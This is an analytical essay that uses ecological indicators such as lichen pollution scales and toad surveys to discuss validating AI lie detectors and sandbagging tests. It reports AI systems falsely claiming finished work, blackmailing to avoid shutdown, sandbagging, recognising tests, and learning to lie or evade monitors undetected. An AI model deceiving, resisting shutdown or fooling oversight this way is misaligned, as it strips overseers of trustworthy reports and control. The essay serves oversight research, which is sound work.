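Agents may be a better source of natural cases. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented a report of search results, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks it had not done. A log of the agent's actions can serve as the reference standard for such claims. The lies are also about the model's own conduct, which a judge can't check from general knowledge.

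To apply the lesson of the collapsed populations, a team should collect these cases by drawing agent runs at random and comparing every report with its log, instead of starting from known incidents. If one report in 1,000 contains a false claim, the team would have to check about 300,000 runs to find 300 such reports. A program could do most of the comparison, but someone would still have to separate lies from careless summaries, for example by checking whether the contrary evidence was in the model's context when it wrote the report.

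AI researchers can collect more data than ecologists, because a model can answer the same question thousands of times, while a lake supplies one record, which may be too short. But ecologists have a theory, critical slowing down, that specifies the conditions under which the signals should appear, so they could work out why the signals failed. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which lies a probe should detect, so a good result on constructed lies gives them no principled reason to expect the same on natural ones.

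A team could test this directly by collecting a censored model's false answers on a censored topic, then instructing the same model to give false answers on similar topics that it normally discusses freely. Because the model and the style of question would be roughly the same in both sets, a detector that caught the instructed falsehoods but missed the censored ones would probably be relying on the instruction. If it caught both at the same false-positive rate, the team would have some evidence that success on constructed cases carries over to natural ones, at least for that model and that kind of lie.

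## When conditions change after validation

An indicator that passes every test can stop working later when the conditions that made it informative change. Britain's best-known lichen scale became much less useful within a few decades, mainly because the air became cleaner.

### Reading sulphur dioxide from tree trunks

Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, harms the algae inside lichens, but some lichen species tolerate far more of it than others. Hawksworth and Rose (1970), in *Qualitative scale for estimating sulphur dioxide air pollution in England and Wales*, used these differences to build a ten-point scale that requires no instruments, and tried it out in pilot surveys. According to Enviropedia's *Lichens*, a trunk with no lichens indicates zone 1, the most polluted air. Only crusty species such as *Lecanora conizaeoides* grow in zone 3, leafy ones can survive in zone 6,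 and rare species such as *Usnea articulata* may grow in zone 10.

Researchers had calibrated the species' tolerances against gas measurements in the field, and laboratory experiments largely confirmed the order of sensitivity. Pescott, Simkin and colleagues (2015), in *Air pollution and its effects on lichens, bryophytes, and lichen-feeding Lepidoptera*, later checked the scale against naturalists' records. They compared records from 1900–1979 and 1980–2013 in 10 km squares, and estimated each square's sulphur dioxide level in 1970. A sensitive species should have been absent from the most polluted squares in the earlier period and present in the later one. For each species, they calculated the sulphur dioxide level above which this change from absence to presence was the most likely outcome.

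| Lichen | Tolerance on the 1970 scale | Level above which a gain was most likely |
|---|---|---|
| *Hypogymnia physodes* | 70 | 58 |
| *Parmelia sulcata* | 70 | 56 |
| *Parmelia saxatilis* | 70 | 42 |
| *Evernia prunastri* | 60 | 37 |
| *Ramalina farinacea* | 60 | 30 |
| *Lecanora chlarotera* | 60 | 25 |
| *Usnea* species | 40 | 26 |

*Approximate sulphur dioxide in micrograms per cubic metre.*

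The order is almost the same, but the later figures are 12 to 35 micrograms lower. The two columns aren't quite comparable, since the later figures are averages over whole squares and depend on how thoroughly people searched. But Pescott and colleagues point out that other work also found the 1970 tolerances too high. The scale apparently ranked the species well but put the cutoffs in the wrong place, which also happens with deception probes.

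### Why the scale failed as the air improved

British sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 6.37 million tonnes in 1970 to 0.43 million in 2012. English Nature's *Lichens in a changing pollution environment* (2004) reports that the average concentration in London fell from over 350 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1970s to 3 in 2001.

Lichens took time to return after sulphur dioxide levels fell. Mark Seaward, a contributor to the English Nature volume, cites a model that put the delay at about five years. During that time, readings from the scale reflect the earlier, more polluted air. Lichens also rarely return in the order in which they disappeared, so Enviropedia restricts the scale to places where sulphur dioxide is increasing.

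The recovery was also uneven. APIS, the UK's Air Pollution Information System, reports that many species are not returning in the same numbers or to the same places, possibly because of nitrogen pollution. Kok van Herk, another contributor to the English Nature volume, found that city trees with acid bark often still had very few lichens, although the air would now support many. Ammonia, which comes mostly from farm animals, makes bark less acid, and without it lichens recovered slowly or not at all. A lack of lichens on a tree could therefore be due to acid bark rather than polluted air.

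One species even came to indicate the opposite of what it once had. *Lecanora conizaeoides* thrived in polluted air, and van Herk calls it "once a perfect indicator" of sulphur dioxide. In the Netherlands it is now found mainly in coastal dunes and the centres of a few large forests, where sulphur dioxide and ammonia levels are the lowest in the country. Van Herk attributes this to the species' sensitivity to nitrogen, which mattered less when sulphur was the dominant pollutant.

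According to *Alkaline air*, ammonia is now the main air pollutant affecting where lichens grow in many parts of Europe. Near a Scottish poultry farm, lichens that prefer acid bark gradually disappeared as ammonia rose from 1 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Pescott and colleagues accept that ammonia can change lichen communities locally, but think the fall in sulphur may explain more of the national spread of nitrogen-tolerant species.

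An indicator can lose its predictive value in this way even if its sensitivity to the original pollutant never changes. Suppose a lichen score responds to sulphur dioxide and, independently, to everything else. The share of its variation that sulphur explains is

r² = V_S / (V_S + V_other)

where V_S is the variance in the score due to sulphur and V_other is the rest. If V_S is 100 and V_other is 16, r² is 0.86. If the differences in sulphur between places shrink to a tenth of their former size, V_S falls to 1 and r² to 0.06. Something similar could happen to a deception score if developers removed most of the differences in deception between their models. Most of the remaining variation in the score might then come from style or subject matter.

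APIS's *SO2 :: Lichens (general)* describes the 1970 scale as still in use but needing downward revision. Lowering the cutoffs would help with the overestimated tolerances, but not with the delay or with nitrogen.

A better response was to recalibrate lichen surveys for the new pollutant. APIS's *Guide to using a lichen based index to nitrogen air quality* (2024) tells surveyors to examine three sides of at least five oak or birch trunks. They count the sides with any nitrogen-sensitive lichen and the sides with any nitrogen-tolerant lichen, and divide each count by the number of trees. The score is the first average minus the second, on a scale from −3 (polluted) to 3 (clean). For example, if across five trees nine sides have sensitive species and six have tolerant ones, the score is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6.

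The surveyors then repeat this on branches. Sensitive lichens can survive on the old bark of the trunk for some time after nitrogen rises, while tolerant species colonise the young bark of the branches. A lower score on the branches than on the trunk therefore suggests that the air is getting worse.

Lichens can still indicate sulphur dioxide where there is enough of it. *Lichens as Biomonitors of Air Quality and Climate* (Colesie and Newsham, 2026) discusses an analysis by Counoy and colleagues of 2,932 sites in 15 countries. The analysis identified 43 species that respond consistently to pollution or climate, including 28 that decline as sulphur dioxide rises. But 40 of the 43 respond to more than one variable, so a new mix of pollutants or a warmer climate could again change what they indicate.

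### Twenty years of counts around two factories

A validation can also depend on the year it is done. For *Weak and inconsistent associations between birch-feeding insects and pollution levels*, Kozlov and Zverev (2026) counted insects at 27 sites around two Russian towns, Volkhov and Syasstroy, every year from 1988 to 2005 and again in 2017 and 2025. Volkhov had an aluminium smelter, later replaced by a fertiliser plant, and Syasstroy has a pulp and paper mill. Emissions fell greatly over this period. At Syasstroy, sulphur dioxide emissions fell a hundredfold in the 1990s.

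For each group of insects in each year, Kozlov and Zverev calculated the correlation between the insects' density and the distance from the factory. About 31 of the 383 correlations (8.1%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 19. Near Syasstroy, pollution appeared to reduce the numbers of *Eriocrania* moths, whose caterpillars tunnel inside birch leaves, in the 1994 data and to increase them in the 2017 data. The other years showed no effect. Someone who compared only 1994 and 2005 would have concluded that cutting emissions had ended the harm.

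Chance is a simpler explanation than a change in the moths' response to pollution, though such a change is possible. If pollution has no effect on an insect, 20 independent yearly tests at the 5% level still have a 26% chance of producing at least two significant results, and two such results are as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same direction. With 24 groups of insects and two towns, we should expect a few such contradictions, so *Eriocrania* may never have been an indicator of pollution at Syasstroy.

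When Kozlov and Zverev combined all the groups, they found slightly more insects near the factories. The difference was about as large after emissions fell as before, which makes pollution a doubtful explanation. Other indicators did track the pollution. The highest fluoride concentration in birch leaves near Volkhov fell from 200 micrograms per gram in 1988 to 32 in 2025. In 1989, spruce needles near both factories lived only about half as long as normal, but by 2025 their lifespan had recovered.

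Published studies can miss this instability. Kozlov and Zverev cite an earlier meta-analysis in which single-year studies found more plant-eating insects near polluters, while years drawn at random from longer records showed no effect on average. A probe tested on only one version of a model has much the same weakness as a single-year study. Testing it on several versions would help to distinguish an indicator that has stopped working from one that only ever appeared to work.

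### Conditions outside the calibration data

An indicator still gives a reading in conditions that none of the calibration sites had, which ecologists call no-analogue conditions. *Novel climates, no-analog communities, and ecological surprises* warns that by 2100 some regions may be warmer than anywhere on Earth today, and that ecological models fitted to modern observations may fail there.

Researchers can check for this problem by measuring how far a new case is from the nearest calibration case. Simpson, in *Analogue Methods in Palaeoecology*, does so when estimating the past acidity of a Scottish loch from diatoms, single-celled algae whose silica shells survive in the mud. The calibration data are diatom counts and acidity measurements from 167 lakes. The squared distance between samples j and k is

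d² = Σ (√x_ij − √x_ik)²

where x_ij is the share of species i in sample j. It is 0 if two samples have the same mix of species and 2 if they have no species in common.

For each layer of mud, Simpson finds the smallest distance to any of the 167 lakes. By a common rule of thumb, a layer has no close analogue if this distance exceeds the 5th percentile of the distances between the lakes, which is 0.574 here. Layers from several periods in the loch's history have no close analogue by this rule, but the method still produces an acidity estimate for them.

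Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, developed a similar check for maps made by machine learning:

1. Put all the input variables on a common scale and weight each by its importance to the model.
2. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training point.
3. Divide it by the average distance between training points, which gives the dissimilarity index.
4. Calculate the same index for every training point, using the nearest point outside its own cross-validation group, and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile.

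In one example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46/2.29, or 1.07. Across 972 simulated mapping tasks, the error inside the cutoff matched the cross-validation error on average, while the error outside it was considerably higher. The software package *waywiser* (2023) uses a later version of the cutoff, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

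A model's own uncertainty estimate may not give this warning. Meyer and Pebesma show an example in which the estimated uncertainty of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, is no higher far from its training data than close to it.

A case can also be new when each of its features is familiar, as *Present and Future Climatic Suitability of Castilleja tenuiflora in Mexico* points out. Suppose a team calibrates a deception monitor on short chats without software tools and long agent tasks with many tool calls. A long chat without tools is within the range for both length and tool use, but the combination is new. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* looks for such combinations with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. For two features x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation r,

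D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.9, a case two standard deviations above average on both features has a distance of 2.1, while a case two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9.

An AI team could calculate these distances from a description of the task or from the model's activations. The distances would help identify unfamiliar cases, but not familiar cases whose meaning had changed. The lichen scale included bare trunks from the start, so no distance measure would have revealed that some of them now indicated acidic bark. A large distance also does not prove that a reading is wrong. The *Castilleja tenuiflora* study treats novelty as a further sign of uncertainty, not as a pass-or-fail test.

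### New versions that recognise more tests

Developers often train a model further or replace it. If the replacement has a different number of activations per layer, the old probe can't run on it, so the problem is obvious. After further training, the probe still runs and its scores may look normal, even though its weights were fitted to the earlier version. Further training seems to have made Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe less accurate.

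Newer versions may also have more evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better on agent transcripts than on chats. The study measured how well models distinguish tests from real use when asked, and they may not make this distinction unprompted.

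In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4 act as an email agent at a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They told the model to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

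These runs may have differed in other ways, so recognition may not explain the whole gap. If it does, and the model recognises a share r of tests, the measured blackmail rate is

r × 6.5% + (1 − r) × 55.1%

The rate is 41% at r = 30% and 16% at r = 80%, so a new version that had only become better at recognising tests would look much safer. An indicator validated against behaviour in tests would have the same error.

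Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering that recognition directly. In a small 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the experimenter found an activation pattern that separated questions framed as a test from the same questions framed as real use, then strengthened or weakened it while the model was deliberately underperforming. Accuracy changed by only 1.8 percentage points across the full range of strengths, no more than with random patterns. This is weak evidence about current frontier models because the changes to the activations were gentle and the model was small.

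The experiment also shows that a measure of evaluation awareness needs its own validation. The pattern at layer 24 had an AUROC of about 0.99 with familiar wording but only 0.64 with new wording, little better than irrelevant features. The pattern at layer 12 still reached 0.90 with new wording.

### Training against a lie detector

The analogy with ecology has an important limit because developers can train a model on the same signal they use to judge it, whereas a lichen grows the same way whether or not someone will inspect it. If training rewards low deception scores, the model can earn the reward by becoming honest or by lying in ways that the detector misses.

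In *Avoiding AI Deception*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which of these happens. Their data set had 65,000 simulated conversations, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicted the facts. They trained lie detectors on 5% of the conversations and used them to flag suspected lies for simulated human raters. The raters preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, but preferred the truth to a flagged lie 88% of the time. Cundy and Gleave then trained several Llama 3 models on these preferences.

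The outcome ranged from about 5% lies to more than 95%, depending mainly on three things:

- **How many lies the detector caught.** When it caught more than 80%, the trained model lied less than 25% of the time. When it caught 60% to 70%, models that generated their own answers during training lied more than 85% of the time.
- **How the model learned.** Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers lied about half as often, on average, as models that tried out their own, and never more than 65% of the time.
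- **How closely training held the model to its honest original.** With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger constraint reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%.

A simple calculation suggests that the models did more than respond to the average reward. If the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model can't influence which ones, a lie beats the truth with probability

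(1 − t) × 0.73 + t × 0.12

This falls below one half once t exceeds 0.38, so a detector that catches 65% of lies should be enough to make honesty the better choice. Many models trained with such detectors still mostly lied, probably because they had shifted towards lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave report that the models that still lied almost always did so without triggering the detector.

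A detector can be very misleading after such training. Suppose a team's detector used to catch 65% of lies and now flags 1% of answers. If the team still assumes the 65% rate and ignores false alarms, it would estimate that 1.5% of answers are lies, when the true figure could be 85%.

Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a lie detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies, the training uses fixed pairs of answers, and a meaningful constraint keeps the model close to an honest one. This seems sensible, but a developer may be unable to confirm that the detector catches more than 90% of the lies that nobody deliberately set up.

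### Signals kept out of training

One response is to train on some signals and keep others only for checking. The model then gets no direct reward for lowering the reserved signals, so they should stay more informative. This is plausible, but it depends on how much the reserved signals have in common with the ones used in training.

Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, trained models to evade monitors that read their activations. Models trained to evade one of the more vulnerable kinds of monitor could also evade others not used in training, though some other kinds remained effective. Ordinary training might do less damage because it doesn't aim to produce evasion. Still, a second probe that resembles the first is a poor backup.

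A developer can also weaken a reserved signal by selecting on it. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are deceptive, and the reserved detector catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the developer keeps only the models that pass, 2 deceptive and 76 honest ones remain, and the deceptive share falls from 20% to 2.6%. But running the same detector on these models again adds nothing, because the two remaining deceptive models are the ones it misses.

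Now suppose the developer retrains the 22 rejected models until they pass, without using the detector's score as a training signal. If half of the 18 deceptive ones become honest and the other half merely stop triggering the detector, all 100 models pass, but 11 are deceptive. The score still influences the models because the developer uses it to decide which ones to retrain and when to stop.

The reply therefore holds best for a signal that differs in kind from the training signal and that the developer rarely consults. A detector held in reserve loses some of its value when the team acts on one of its warnings. A direct test would be to train a model organism against one detector and compare how many independently labelled lies a reserved detector catches before and after the training.

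### When to validate again

Some changes should trigger a new validation straight away. The following list is a proposal, based on the failures above.

| Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Sensitivity and false alarms on new answers from the new version |
| A replacement model | The whole validation, starting with the labels |
| New tasks, tools or users | The share of cases far from the calibration data, and accuracy on a labelled sample of them |
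| More evaluation awareness | Whether behaviour in tests still matches behaviour in real use |
| Training or selection on the indicator | Sensitivity to new lies, with labels that don't depend on the indicator |
| Two indicators that used to agree now disagree | A sample of the disagreements, by hand |

Teams can monitor some of these triggers automatically. With Meyer and Pebesma's suggested cutoff, about 5% of cases should count as unfamiliar if nothing has changed, or about 50 in a sample of 1,000, give or take 14. If 80 are unfamiliar, the mix of cases has almost certainly changed.

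Checking whether a detector has become less sensitive requires labelled lies, but a few dozen can be enough to detect a large drop. If the detector's sensitivity was 0.90, testing it on about 35 new lies gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.75, with roughly a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 0.85 with the same error rates takes about 250.

Teams should also repeat the validation on a fixed schedule, because some changes give no visible sign that it is needed. Nitrogen affected lichens for decades while sulphur masked its effects, so surveyors who waited for a visible reason to recalibrate would have kept misinterpreting the lichens on the trees.

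## Indicators of hidden capability

It is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it is lying, because proving ability doesn't require knowing what the model believes or intends. Solving a hard problem unaided is enough. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it may have been unlucky, been poorly prompted, or failed on purpose. Ecologists have a similar difficulty when they look for an animal and don't find it.

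### Toads that nobody heard

In the spring of 2000, volunteers visited 29 wetlands around Washington and Baltimore after sundown and listened for American toads for three minutes per visit. They heard toads at 10, or 34%. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) estimated in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* that toads were present at about 49%, so the volunteers probably missed them at about four wetlands. Spring peepers, a kind of frog, were harder to miss. Volunteers heard them at 83% of the wetlands, and the estimate was 85%.

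Ecologists call this problem imperfect detection. If toads live at a pond and each visit has a chance p of detecting them, the chance that k visits all miss them is

(1 − p)^k

The same formula applies to a model that succeeds at a task in 5% of its attempts. It has a 36% chance of failing all of its first 20 attempts, and a tester would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%.

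The occupancy model of MacKenzie and colleagues adds ψ, the probability that the species is present at all. For a pond where k visits detected nothing,

P(no detections) = ψ(1 − p)^k + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers ponds where toads were present but every visit missed them, and the second covers ponds without toads. Ponds with at least one detection make it possible to estimate p, because they show how often a visit misses toads that are there.

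Suppose volunteers visit 100 ponds twice. They hear toads on both visits at 20 ponds, on one visit at 40, and on neither at 40. If p, the chance of hearing toads on a single visit to an occupied pond, is 0.5, volunteers are twice as likely to hear them on exactly one visit as on both, which matches the counts of 40 and 20. They would miss the toads on both visits at a quarter of the occupied ponds, so the 60 ponds with detections are three quarters of the occupied ones. That makes 80 occupied ponds, including 20 where nobody heard toads.

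A proposed use of the occupancy model is to treat tasks as ponds and attempts as visits, and so estimate the share of tasks that an AI model can do at all. One assumption of the method is that a pond doesn't gain or lose its toads during the survey. That assumption is easier to meet with an AI model, because its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it processes text) can stay exactly the same between attempts.

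The occupancy model's assumption that there are no false detections is harder to meet. Observers sometimes record a species where it is absent (Miller 2011, *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*). Similarly, an AI model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and an agent may find the answer key instead of solving the problem. One success therefore proves an ability only if luck and cheating are implausible.

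The simple version also assumes that p is the same for every prompt. Suppose half of a team's prompts give the model a 10% chance of success and the other half give it none, for an average of 5%. If the team picks a new prompt at random for each of 20 attempts, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. If it picks one prompt at random and repeats it 20 times, that chance rises to 56%. Testers should therefore vary the prompt as well as repeat it.

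MacKenzie and colleagues also advise distrusting an estimate close to 100% when p is below 0.15, particularly with fewer than seven visits, because it is then hard to tell from the data whether a pond had no toads or everyone missed them. Hard tasks often have a p this low, but another attempt by a model usually costs much less than another trip to a pond.

### Why more attempts do not expose withholding

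The formula breaks down if the model is failing on purpose. Let w be the chance that it withholds the ability throughout a test. Then

P(all k attempts fail) = w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^k

If w is 0.8 and p is 0.05, the probability that every attempt fails is 87% for 20 attempts and 80% for 1,000, and it never falls below w no matter how many attempts the tester makes. A tester who ignored w would conclude after 1,000 failures that the ability was almost certainly absent.

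The occupancy model can't correct for this. If the toads at a pond always fell silent when a volunteer arrived, the records would look just like those from a pond without toads. MacKenzie and colleagues let p depend on conditions such as air temperature, but to estimate the effect of those conditions they needed some visits on which toads called. Similarly, the tester has to find conditions in which the AI model stops withholding its capability. That is harder if the AI model can recognise each new version of the test as a test.

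### Measuring the overhang

A team that has tried several ways of eliciting an ability can calculate

measured overhang = best elicited score − default score

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, according to the *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the test. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The measured overhang is therefore 29.7 percentage points.

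The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for an earlier version of the model at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
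|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The size of an overhang depends heavily on which default the tester chose. At low effort, the model scored 17.5% with the standard setup but could reach 98% with an adapted one. The best adapted run, at high effort, scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

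Such a gap can arise without the model hiding anything. OpenAI had investigated a similar one in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored much lower on these games than its other achievements suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI already used the better settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, so the test had understated what the model could do in ordinary use.

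ARC Prize reports both setups because they serve different purposes. The standard setup compares models under identical conditions, which is fair to competing developers. A safety team that wants to know what a model could do should use the higher score.

Even the higher score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompts, other tools or further training might raise it. A score of 100% can't rise, but the model might also have solved harder games that the test doesn't contain, so the overhang is at least 29.7 points.

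There is also a small risk of overestimating capability. A team that tries many setups and keeps the best score is partly selecting for luck, as it would be when choosing the best of many probes or indicator beetles. The team should rerun the best setup on new tasks before reporting its score.

### Adding noise to a model's weights

Thorough elicitation can take a lot of work, so evaluators would like a cheap sign that a model can do better than its score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, look for one by damaging the model slightly:

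1. Test the unmodified model.
2. Add a small random number to each of many weights and test it again.
3. Repeat with new random numbers and with larger ones.
4. Check whether the score rises above the original at any level of noise.

Noise normally lowers a model's score, and more noise lowers it further. But a sandbagging model must have a mechanism that makes it fail when it could succeed. If this mechanism is more fragile than the underlying ability, a moderate amount of noise will disrupt it first and raise the score.

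The reference standard is mostly the researchers' knowledge of which models they had caused to sandbag. Across models of various designs and sizes, and several ways of producing sandbagging, Tice and colleagues found that the sandbagging models improved with noise while the others got predictably worse. Mistral Large (about 120 billion parameters) underperformed although nobody had instructed it to, and adding noise brought out its full performance. This result is the most interesting because it is the closest to a natural case.

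If adding noise improves a model's score on a multiple-choice test, the improvement may only reflect random answering. Random answers to four-option questions score 25% on average. A model that deliberately avoids the right answers might score 5%, and noise that scrambled its answers would raise that to 25%. The rise would be evidence that something had been steering the model away from the right answers, but it would not show that the model could score 80%.

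Scores can also improve by luck. Suppose an honest model has a true score of 60% on tests of 100 questions. If a team tests 20 noisy copies whose ability is unchanged and whose results are independent, the best copy will typically score about nine points above its true score. The team can check for this by testing that copy on new questions, and by running the same search on models known to be honest to see how much their scores rise.

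When noise improves a model's score, the main alternative to sandbagging is that the model was under-elicited. It might habitually refuse certain questions or answer too briefly, and noise could disrupt that habit as easily as a plan to fail. An improvement larger than luck and guessing could explain shows that the original score was too low, but not that the model was sandbagging. A lack of improvement shows even less, because the mechanism that holds the score down may withstand noise as well as the ability does.

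### Asking the same question in different words

A tester without access to the weights can use cross-context consistency (C³), the rewording method from *Same Question, Different Lies*. The method assumes that real limitations are more stable than pretended ones.

In its simplest version, C³ converts each answer into an embedding and measures how far apart two answers are by the cosine distance,

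distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u and v are the embeddings. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The method averages the distances, and a high average is a sign of sandbagging. It needs no training examples and no answer key, so a tester could even use it on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

The reference standard is again sandbagging that researchers arranged, by prompting models or further training them to underperform. Some scenarios gave explicit instructions and others were more naturalistic. C³ has a 67% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, so a flag from it multiplies the odds of sandbagging by about 13. That is useful, but Lin and colleagues say that "the problem remains open".

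The weak point in the rationale for C³ is the assumption that honestly confused models answer consistently. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 frontier models on 493 sets of logically related questions and found frequent contradictions. For example, a model might accept "if A, then B" but reject "if not B, then not A", which means the same thing. The result shows that models with no evident reason to hide anything can be inconsistent. It doesn't refute the rationale for C³, because the questions are not simple rewordings of each other.

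Under-elicitation would also make answers inconsistent, because a model near the limit of its ability may answer a question correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. Conversely, a sandbagging model that chose its wrong answers by a fixed rule would look consistent.

Looking for a difference in a predicted direction can make the comparison more specific. *Playing Dumb*, a LessWrong post, used two versions of biosecurity questions, a formal one that resembled a test and a casual one that resembled a message from an ordinary user. When the models were told to sandbag, accuracy differed by more than 50% between the versions. Without that instruction, the difference was negligible. General confusion should affect both versions about equally, so a large gap in favour of the casual one is harder to explain without sandbagging. However, the comparison requires an answer key, and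 it would fail if the model also recognised the casual questions as part of a test.

### Sandbagging or poor elicitation

A team could borrow the idea of an interaction to separate the two explanations further. It would run the same measurement on dangerous questions and on harmless ones of similar difficulty, then compare the results. Suppose noise raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on the dangerous questions and from 70% to 72% on the harmless ones. The difference between the gains is

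(60 − 40) − (72 − 70) = 18 points

A general problem with the test setup should affect both sets, so it probably would not cause most of the 18 points. Safety training could still be a cause, since developers train models to be unhelpful on dangerous topics in particular. The team would have to check for refusals, including partial or evasive ones, before suspecting sandbagging. No published study appears to have combined noise injection with this control.

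Refusals are a realistic alternative to sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed its recent test runs and found some soft refusals but no overt signs of sandbagging. In the institute's blinded auditing game of December 2025, none of ten methods reliably distinguished sandbagging models from honest ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) suggests that robust elicitation may be more practical than detection.

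Elicitation is a better use of effort for a developer who only needs to know how dangerous a model's abilities are, because the developer has to plan for the higher score whatever caused the lower one. The cause matters more when the developer has to decide whether to trust the model, because a model that failed one test deliberately may be deceptive elsewhere. A failure caused by losing its notes between moves does not raise that concern.

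### Benchmark scores and novices in a laboratory

Many capability tests are indicators. A question-and-answer benchmark in biology is cheap to run, and people use the score to judge how much a model could help someone do laboratory work. The reference standard is to measure that help directly, which is expensive because it requires people, a laboratory and a lot of time.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made such a measurement in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a list of objectives and a fully equipped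 laboratory, but no protocols or teacher. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Hong and colleagues chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and participants could switch freely among them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

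| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion of all three that forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |
| Completion of all three that the planners assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The main outcome gives no sign that the models helped, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial can miss a real effect, just as a survey can miss toads that are present. If the models had doubled the odds, two independent trials of this size would both have missed it 41% of the time.

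There are hints of a modest benefit elsewhere in the data. The difference in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was larger and significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), though leaving out the others can introduce bias. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but these comparisons are far from independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

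After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could plausibly lower the success rate or more than double it.

### How well the benchmarks had predicted the result

Nobody has a formula that converts a benchmark score into a laboratory success rate. The closest thing to a prediction is a companion survey in which subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. In the AI group 5.2% finished, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%, which excludes the forecast. In the other group 6.6% finished, which is compatible with the forecast given the small numbers.

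However, the forecasters' ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25, is within the trial's confidence interval for the ratio between the groups (0.24 to 2.62). The trial shows that the forecasters expected far too many novices with AI to succeed, but it doesn't rule out their view that AI would roughly double the success rate.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why good benchmark scores did not lead to more success. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. On the cloning task, for example, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The second is that some of the skills are hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

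The other possible explanation is that participants failed to draw out what the models could do. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. This would be a capability overhang caused by the user, where the benchmark is closer to the best elicited score and the novices' results are closer to the default. The evidence is mixed, because participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be partly right.

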